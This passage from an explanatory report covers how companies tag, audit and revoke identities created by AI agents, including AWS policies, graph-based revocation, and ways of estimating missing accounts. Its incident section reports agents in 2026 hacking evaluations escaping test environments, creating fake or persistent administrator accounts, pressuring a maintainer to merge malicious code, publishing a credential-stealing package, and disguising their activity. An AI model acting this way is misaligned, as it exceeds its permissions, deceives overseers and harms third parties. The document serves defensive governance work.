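Role A's own parent, agent-role-build, needs a narrower measure because every run of the build agent uses it. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* warns that revoking a role's sessions cuts off everyone currently using the role and can cost them unsaved work. The administrator can instead deny the one session named "r-317". This policy, which she attaches to agent-role-build, adapts an example from AWS:

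```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "*",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringLike": { "aws:userid": "AROAEXAMPLE:r-317" }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

"AROAEXAMPLE" stands for the role's permanent identifier, and the text after the colon is the session name. Other runs of the build agent can continue. The policy doesn't cover the sub-agent's session, which has a different name and belongs to role A.

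**The children follow their parent.** The administrator, or a script, works down from role A:

```
to_visit = [role A]
seen = {}
while to_visit is not empty:
    p = remove the first item from to_visit
    if p is not in seen:
        add p to seen
        disable p
        add every identity whose parent is p to to_visit
```

The script disables each identity before it searches for that identity's children. If it searched first, the identity could create another child after the search but before being disabled. Log entries can arrive late, so she should rerun the script every few minutes until it finds nothing new.

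The first pass finds B, and it finds D only because the company recorded role A as a parent alongside the vendor administrator's account. For B, she deactivates C and any second key, and attaches a policy that denies every action. She adds the policy because the attacker may already have used C to obtain temporary credentials, which might still work after C is deactivated.

**Tokens must be revoked separately** if a system still accepts them after their identity is deleted. In AWS, policies that deny every action are usually enough to block them, because AWS checks permissions on every request.

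The most dangerous token in this incident belongs to a vendor administrator, and the sub-agent used it to register D. The run or an attacker may have kept a copy. If the company disabled only D, anyone with that copy could register another client. The administrator should therefore have the token revoked and replaced, even though other programs that use it will stop working until they receive the new one.

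**The vendor has to disable D** because the client and its tokens are in the vendor's systems. The company should give the vendor the client identifier, d-7f3a, and ask it to disable the client, revoke the client's tokens, list any other clients registered with the same administrator's token, and send a log of D's activity. The company should send the first message as soon as the investigation finds D, since a reply could take hours. The formal request comes fifth because the company can complete the earlier steps without outside help.

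The company should also ask about unfinished requests. Zhou and Zhang note that some services can cancel a submitted request or report whether it completed, while others can do only part of this. An export that D requested at 14:55 might still arrive after the vendor has disabled D. Zhou and Zhang add that a remedy such as a refund can't reverse an unauthorised disclosure, so revoking access doesn't recover data that has already left.

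**The administrator should test the revocation last**, using access that worked before. With a copy of C, she could try to list the tables in the reporting database from a company server. Being refused payroll data would not show that the revocation worked, since B never had permission to read it. She should repeat the test after a few minutes, to give the policy changes time to spread, and watch the logs for refused attempts from the unfamiliar address.

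If an identity in one AWS account tries and fails to assume a role in another, AWS doesn't record the refusal in the target account's CloudTrail. She has to look for such attempts in B's own account.

### Practising the procedure

A company can rehearse all this to find out how long it takes. Borah proposes judging a company's control of agent identities by how long a compromised credential remains usable. He argues that this is a better measure than inventory coverage, since a company can inventory 94% of its agent identities and still not know how quickly it could stop any of them. He wants companies to have a tested way to revoke access within seconds.

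The measure is useful, but it has two weaknesses. A company often doesn't learn when the compromise happened, so in practice it has to measure from the alert. Borah also claims that the time can be short only if the company knows its identities, their owners and their permissions. That would be true of an average over all identities, but a company with thousands of unknown accounts could still complete a drill with one familiar test key in 20 seconds. A colleague should therefore pick the identity at random from the creation log and give the administrator only the key's identifier.

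The drill should also time each part separately. In the incident above, the company might make C useless by 15:12 but wait until 16:40 for the vendor to disable D. Reporting only 15:12 would hide the vendor's delay. A target of "seconds" is unrealistic for a vendor that handles such requests by email.

### Revoking by agent, human, task or parent

The administrator started from role A, but the tags allow her to select identities in other ways. Suppose 160 agent-created identities are active at 15:00:

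| Revoke everything with the same | Identities affected | Suits | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, counting all the build agent's runs and their sub-agents | 90 | A fault in the agent's instructions or tools | Every team that uses the build agent loses work |
| Run, r-318 | 2 | Planted instructions that reached only that run | Little, but role A remains |
| Human, u-4821 | 12 | A stolen login belonging to the engineer | The engineer's other jobs stop, including scheduled ones |
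| Task, CHG-2207 | 5 | A cancelled or fraudulent task | The move stops, and so do another agent's tests under the same ticket |
| Parent, role A and its descendants | 3 | Misuse of role A or anything created under it | The rest of the move stops |

The numbers are invented, but the differences are realistic. Revoking the fewest identities isn't always the best choice. If an attacker had stolen the engineer's login, revoking role A and its descendants would leave nine other identities that the attacker might have requested.

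Revoking by agent requires the register of runs, because a search for agent IDs that begin with "build-agent" would miss B and D, whose IDs begin with "sub-agent". Revoking by task works only if every agent entered the right ticket.

Revoking access by originating human takes two actions, one for role sessions and one for B. AWS gives an example policy that denies every role session with a particular source identity, without affecting other users of those roles. It also describes using service control policies to revoke a specific user's sessions across an organisation. Neither method would stop B, because a program that uses C has no source identity, so the administrator would have to find B through its originating human tag. If the engineer's own sessions carry the same source identity, denying it would also lock the engineer out, perhaps when the investigation needs their help.

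For the 15:00 incident, role A and its descendants are the best starting point, because they include the role r-318 worked under and everything r-318 created. If the investigation shows that the build agent's instructions were at fault, she can extend the revocation to the agent's other runs.

### When access comes from more than one source

Working down from a parent is simple as long as each identity depends on that parent alone. But an agent that does specialised work may receive access from several others. Suppose the build agent asks a checking agent to compare the two databases, and the finance team's month-end agent has separately authorised it to read the same data. The checking agent then passes results to a charting agent at another company:

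```
engineer        -> build agent     -> checking agent -> charting agent
finance manager -> month-end agent -> checking agent
```

If the administrator withdraws the build agent's authorisation and disables everything below it, she also stops the month-end reports. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) call this over-revocation in *VERA*. The opposite error, under-revocation, could occur if the month-end agent weren't involved. The checking agent and the charting agent should then both lose access, but a script that covers only the company's own systems would miss the charting agent.

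VERA's rule avoids both errors by revoking individual authorisations. Each arrow in the diagram is one authorisation, and an agent keeps its access as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from an approved starting point, here the engineer or the finance manager. If G is the whole graph, e is the withdrawn arrow and reach(G) is everything that such a path can reach, the agents that lose access are:

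```
T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})
```

The backslash means "without". The formula takes everything that had access before the withdrawal and removes everything that still has it afterwards. The result is the set of agents for which every path included e. In the diagram, withdrawing the arrow from the build agent to the checking agent affects nobody else, because both later agents can still trace their access to the finance manager. An agent keeps a permission only if the second path also covers it. If only the build agent had allowed the checking agent to write data, the checking agent would lose that ability but could still read data.

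When the administrator withdraws several authorisations together, as she would if both agents turned out to be compromised, the program has to remove all the withdrawn arrows first and then calculate once. Withdrawing either arrow into the checking agent alone affects nobody, so a program that calculated the two results separately and combined them would revoke nothing, even though removing both arrows leaves the checking agent and the charting agent with no valid path.

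Liu and colleagues tested how often the shortcut fails. They generated 200 random graphs of 80 agents each and chose 39,991 sets of two to four arrows leading into shared agents. Combining separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases, and never missed more than five. The error isn't rare in such graphs, but the 21% doesn't measure how often a company would encounter it, because they chose arrows that led into shared agents.

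Their main test used LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each and recorded which agent authorised which. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had several sources of access. They then replayed 1,960 withdrawals on the recorded graphs:

| Method | Withdrawals handled exactly | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| VERA's rule | 100% | None |
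| Revoke everything below the withdrawn authorisation | 35.7% | Cut off the shared agent in all 320 selected cases where it had another valid path |
| Revoke only within one organisation's systems | 49.0% | Missed agents in all 880 cases that crossed an organisational boundary |

Liu and colleagues used VERA's rule to define the correct answer, so the 100% is not an independent finding. The other two rows are more informative because they show how far common methods depart from that rule. But 18 of the 25 combinations were variations on a single customer-support workflow, and the repeated runs were deterministic, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary companies.

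Liu and colleagues also examined the code of 28 LangGraph applications written by others. Of the 47 workflow graphs they extracted, 31 had a step that could follow from more than one earlier step. This suggests that sharing also occurs outside their own test, although one step leading to another doesn't necessarily pass on any permissions.

VERA also lets another company check a revocation without contacting a central server. Each authorisation is a signed record, and the organisation running the receiving agent signs a list of every authorisation that agent has accepted. The list prevents a dishonest sender from hiding the month-end agent's authorisation to make the checking agent look cut off. In the LangGraph test, the checks rejected all 260 attempts to hide an authorisation and all 500 revocations signed by someone without the authority. The calculation took about two milliseconds for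 2,000 agents, and checking the signatures took just under half a second.

VERA doesn't deliver the revocation, so a vendor that hasn't received it will keep granting access. The rule also works only where any one authorisation is sufficient. If a company requires two approvals for access to payroll data, losing either should end the access, but under this rule the access would continue as long as one approval remained.

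More importantly for the 15:00 incident, a second authorisation doesn't make a compromised agent or account safe. If the checking agent had followed planted instructions, the administrator should disable it even though the month-end agent still authorised it. Liu and colleagues accept that revoking everything an agent holds is appropriate when somebody has stolen its key. B falls into that category. VERA's rule is better suited to ending a task or deciding what happens to uncompromised agents that share an authorisation with a compromised one.

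The four tags and the parent identity describe only an identity's creation, so they aren't enough to apply the rule. If the month-end agent received permission to use B at 14:00, B's parent would still be role A, and an administrator working from the tags would see only one of the two paths. A company whose agents share identities should therefore also log each later authorisation, including who granted it, to whom, for which permission and until when.

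## What tagging cannot show when creation cannot be prevented

A company must find an identity before it can audit or revoke it. The administrator could find OAuth client D because the company had recorded its registration. If the sub-agent had instead opened an account on the vendor's public sign-up page, the company might have had no tag, no log entry and no reason to look for the account.

### Why a company may be unable to prevent creation

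Sometimes an agent's work requires it to create identities. An agent that installs programs may need to make a service account for each one, so the company can't withhold this power without giving up the agent. A broker limits this power, but it still creates an account whenever a request passes its tests.

Some platforms, such as GitHub, have no creation check. An agent may also be unapproved, such as a coding assistant that an engineer runs under her own account. A policy for callers marked as agents would not apply to it.

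The company has the least control over accounts with outside services, because the vendor decides who may sign up and what information it keeps. For client D, protecting the administrator's token would have helped, but another vendor might not require a token at all.

### Identities that agents created during tests in 2026

Three organisations disclosed incidents in the summer of 2026 in which agents attacked real systems during tests of their hacking ability. In all three, agents created identities that nobody had asked for.

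The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models before their public release. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure a project maintainer, who reviews proposed changes, to approve the code. The attempt failed because a human reviewer recognised the code as malicious. The agent also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

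Anthropic had disclosed cases of its own on 30 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In one run, Mythos 5 opened an email account, used it to register with PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and published a malicious package there. The package collected credentials from a security company, and the model used them to get further into that company's systems. The run therefore involved both identities the model created and credentials it stole.

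An earlier incident at OpenAI had prompted Anthropic's review. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI also found that an agent had created a persistent user on an internal OpenAI service for software packages. Its staff later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

At Hugging Face, the agents mostly took over access that already existed. They started with users' credentials that were publicly visible online, then collected more from inside the company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to several credentials and doesn't mention new accounts, though the company wrote it in the first days of its investigation. The closest thing to a created identity that OpenAI describes is an outside machine that agents enrolled in Hugging Face's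 private network. The news site The Decoder reports that the incident also affected four existing accounts on four services, two of them with read-only access.

The conditions were unusual in every case. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules, although agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. Anthropic incorrectly told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, so they mostly treated real systems as part of the exercise. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, and its main model was a research prototype.

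The counts are a poor guide to how often a company's build agent would do something similar. AISI's 19 actions came mainly from one sustained effort by one agent, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. But the incidents show that an agent can create accounts as a step towards a goal without being told to.

### Identities that nobody sees

The fake identities in AISI's test belonged to an outside platform, so a list of AISI's own accounts would not have included them. An agent trying to deceive a maintainer also has no reason to say truthfully who is behind an account.

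AISI discovered the activity when its security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through a service that hides where traffic comes from. Staff then read the agent's records. Tagging can help with this kind of investigation, but only indirectly. An administrator who sees traffic to an unfamiliar vendor can quickly check whether an approved client explains it, as long as all the company's approved clients have tags. If half of them don't, the suspicious account is hard to tell apart from the many other unexplained ones.

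The missing control is a limit on what the agent can reach. The company could let the build agent's machines connect only to addresses the job needs, and let only the broker reach vendors' registration addresses. AISI now requires its teams to justify internet access for an evaluation instead of granting it by default.

Such limits are harder to set when a vendor uses one address for both registration and ordinary requests. The company then needs a relay that inspects each request and can refuse some. The relay also needs protection. OpenAI's agents reached the internet mainly by exploiting the internal package service, one of the few systems they could use.

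Denying an agent the right to create identities inside the company doesn't stop it from signing up for accounts with outside services. Those services can make signing up harder, but that may only delay the agent. Mythos 5 failed several times to meet one email provider's requirements before it found another that would accept it.

A service could instead require proof that a real person or company stands behind each account. Chan and colleagues call this identity binding in their 2025 paper on infrastructure for agents. One purpose is to deter Sybil attacks, in which somebody uses many fake identities to distort a system such as an online vote. The fake supporters in AISI's test were a small version of this. Chan and colleagues also warn that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and endanger some users, so not every service should require identity binding. The company also can't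 impose it on a vendor.

If the company finds such an account, it also depends on the vendor to close it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that AISI reported the account its agent had created, and GitHub then suspended it.

### Identities that somebody sees too late

Suppose an administrator reviews new identities at 09:00 every day. The sub-agent registers client D at 13:40 and finishes copying the vendor's customer list at 13:50. The administrator first sees D more than 19 hours later. D's expiry at 17:00 also comes more than three hours too late to stop the copying.

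The agents in the 2026 incidents often acted too quickly for a daily review to catch them in time. Mythos 5's package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and in that time it ran on 15 real systems. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, during a weekend.

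Discovery took much longer:

| Activity | Began | Found | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned actions in AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | An alert about network traffic |
| Earliest of Anthropic's incidents | April | 24 July | A review of old test records |
| Persistent user on OpenAI's package service | 26 June or later | 5 July | An investigation after the service became unavailable |

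The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions themselves.

A faster alert helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Staff traced the activity to a hacking evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents kept using their access to the package service until heavy activity made the service unavailable on 4 July. If every legitimate account on that service had been tagged, an hourly search for untagged accounts might have found the persistent user sooner. But the agents had administrator access, so they might have been able to add plausible tags.

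To prevent harm that takes only minutes, a control has to take effect before the identity can do anything. The control can be an automatic check for ordinary accounts, but a person should approve the few that could do serious damage, such as an identity that can grant permissions or one registered with an outside vendor. Quarantining identities at creation also gives a slow reviewer time to decide.

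Monitoring can also stop an action in progress. AISI detected its agents through general security monitoring, after much of the activity had happened. It is now adding monitoring that runs during each evaluation and can block actions outside the agreed limits. Hugging Face has changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

Tags are most useful after an intrusion has been discovered. Hugging Face had to reconstruct the intrusion into its systems from more than 17,000 recorded events, and used AI agents to do in hours what would usually take days. An agent ID on each created identity would shorten such a search by grouping the identities from one run. It would not help with stolen credentials, because the tags describe only an account's creation.

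### Tags that are false

An agent that can create administrators may also be able to write anything in their tags, and it may have a reason to falsify them. When someone publicly challenged the code from AISI's agent, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. An agent that behaved like this inside a company could tag an administrator with another run's ID or an invented ticket number.

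A tag can also mislead when no one intends to deceive. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the package service, so an agent ID taken from that credential would have looked complete but would not have identified a particular run.

Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe as a precedent for trusting a label too much. The company certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them at all. One study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, probably because sites with something to hide had more reason to seek the certificate (adverse selection). Similarly, an agent trying to keep an account has a reason to fill in every field, so complete tags are weak evidence that an identity is harmless.

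The remedy is to take the tag's values from a source other than the agent, sign them where an outsider must check them, and keep a copy in a log that the agent can't change. Even a false tag can then be useful. If client D's agent ID were "build-agent:r-309" but the register showed that r-309 had ended the day before, the administrator would have a reason to investigate.

### True tags on a harmful identity

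Suppose Anthropic's test had required the four fields on the PyPI account and Mythos 5 had filled them in honestly:

| Field | An honest value |
|---|---|
| Agent ID | The test run in which Mythos 5 opened the account |
| Originating human | The researcher who started the test |
| Creation reason | To publish a package for the hacking exercise |
| Expiry | The end of the test |

All four tag values would have been correct, and the package would still have run on 15 real systems. Early in the run, the model's written reasoning noted that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then rationalized treating the environment as a simulation. Asking for a more detailed creation reason would only have recorded the same mistake in more detail.

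Similarly, if the engineer asks for the reporting database to be moved, the sub-agent could misunderstand which copy is the old one and delete the wrong data, even though service account B's tags are all correct.

To prevent harm from an identity an agent creates, the company has to limit what the identity can do. It could give the identity read-only access and require a person to approve any deletion. If an agent might publish something outside the company, a person should approve it first, because removing a package doesn't undo what it did on the machines that installed it. The administrator can still use the tags to find out whom to call and which other identities came from the same run, which makes revocation faster.

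### Estimating how many identities are missing

The percentage of agent-created identities with all four tags covers only the identities that the company knows about, so it can rise when the records get worse. Suppose the inventory has 980 identities, 960 of them fully tagged. If 10 of the 20 untagged ones drop out of the inventory, the tagged share rises from 98% to 99% without anyone adding a tag.

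The company can estimate how many identities it is missing by comparing two separate inventories. Suppose it finds 900 identities in creation logs and 800 in sign-in records, with 720 appearing in both.

The creation list therefore includes 720 of the 800 identities in the sign-in list, or 90%. If it also includes 90% of all identities, its 900 entries imply a total of 1,000:

```
estimated total  = 900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000
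found at least once = 900 + 800 - 720 = 980
estimated unseen = 1,000 - 980 = 20
```

Ecologists count animals the same way. They mark the ones they catch, release them, and check what share of a second catch is marked. With numbers as large as these, chance alone would rarely move the estimate by more than about 10.

The assumptions are a bigger source of error. Both lists have to cover the same period. If identities last four hours and the company compiled one list on Monday and the other on Tuesday, the lists might have almost nothing in common and the estimate would be far too high. The company also has to recognise the same identity in both lists, even if the logs use different names for it.

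The most important assumption is that the lists are independent, meaning that an identity's absence from one doesn't make it more likely to be absent from the other. Deliberate concealment breaks this assumption because an agent hiding an account has a reason to keep it out of every list. For example, an account opened on a vendor's public sign-up page would appear in neither the company's creation logs nor its sign-in records.

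| Situation | Identities matched in both lists | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assumptions hold | 720 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The company fails to match 20 identities because their names differ | 700 | About 1,029 | 1,000 |
| Agents have hidden another 200 identities from both lists | 720 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

In the last row, the company would still estimate 20 unseen identities when there were 220, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error. Its tagged share would be 80%, not 98%. Accidental gaps can have a similar effect. If nobody has connected a newly acquired subsidiary's cloud account to the logging system, its identities will be missing from both lists.

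The 20 is therefore best read as an estimate of accidental omissions, and the true number could be much higher. A third list drawn from different evidence, such as network records of visits to sign-up pages or payments to software vendors, might reveal accounts missing from both of the company's other lists.

### Whether visibility is worth having without prevention

The best-known argument for keeping records of agents, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), predates most of these tools. It defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and examines three ways to get this information: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

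Chan and colleagues started their argument from the way people supervise other people. Employers review their staff's work, shareholders receive audited accounts, and citizens can request government records. None of these prevents every abuse, but without information nobody can hold the responsible person to account or tell whether the rules work. They accepted that visibility can be expensive and intrusive, but still considered it a necessary part of governing agents. They wanted the measures they proposed to be studied further rather than adopted immediately.

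They also wrote that stopping a harmful agent might require stopping its sub-agents, but that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created one. Two years later, a company can solve part of this problem on platforms that log which agent made each identity, but still not for accounts that an agent opens elsewhere.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt, one of the paper's authors, keeps visibility as a goal in his later work but is more doubtful about what monitoring can achieve. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), an earlier version of his 2026 law review article, points out that developers can design agents to record their own activity automatically, which could make them easier to examine than human employees in some respects. But agents work at a speed and scale that ordinary monitoring can't match. Kolt (2026) argues that monitoring and enforcement might therefore be ineffective, and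 that governing agents requires new technical and legal infrastructure.

The main objection to relying on tags is that they don't prevent harmful actions. If client D has permission to export customer data, D can export it whether or not its four fields are correct. Preventing the export requires runtime authorisation, which checks each action when the agent attempts it and refuses any that the task doesn't allow.

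The 2026 incidents support this objection. In several of AISI's cases, the outcome depended on a person noticing something wrong, not on a technical barrier, and AISI concludes that containment shouldn't rely on a model's restraint. Anthropic says the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour in its tests. This is the company's judgement of its own products, but it concerns controls that can stop an action, and better record-keeping would not have done that.

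Runtime authorisation also has gaps. It covers only actions that pass through a system the company controls, so it would not detect client D exporting data directly from the vendor to another outside service. It also needs some of the information that the tags hold. A program can't determine whether B may read the payroll database without a record of which task B belongs to and what that task permits.

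The later paper by Chan and colleagues brings the two approaches closer together by adding "oversight layers". An oversight layer monitors an agent's actions and lets a person or a trusted program reject one before it takes effect. It also records who approved what, so it provides visibility as a by-product. Chan and colleagues note that one company can benefit from such a layer even if nobody else adopts it.

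Where a company controls the platform, keeping records alone would be hard to justify. Removing an unnecessary permission from an agent is easy and prevents some identities from being created, so the company should do that before working for months to perfect its tags. The case for records as a minimum is strongest where the company can't refuse the identity, such as a client that has to exist in a vendor's system. For client D, it takes seconds to log the run, the engineer, the reason and the end date in the company's own records. The log entry wouldn't stop D from misusing its access, but it would give the administrator the client identifier that the vendor needs to shut D down.
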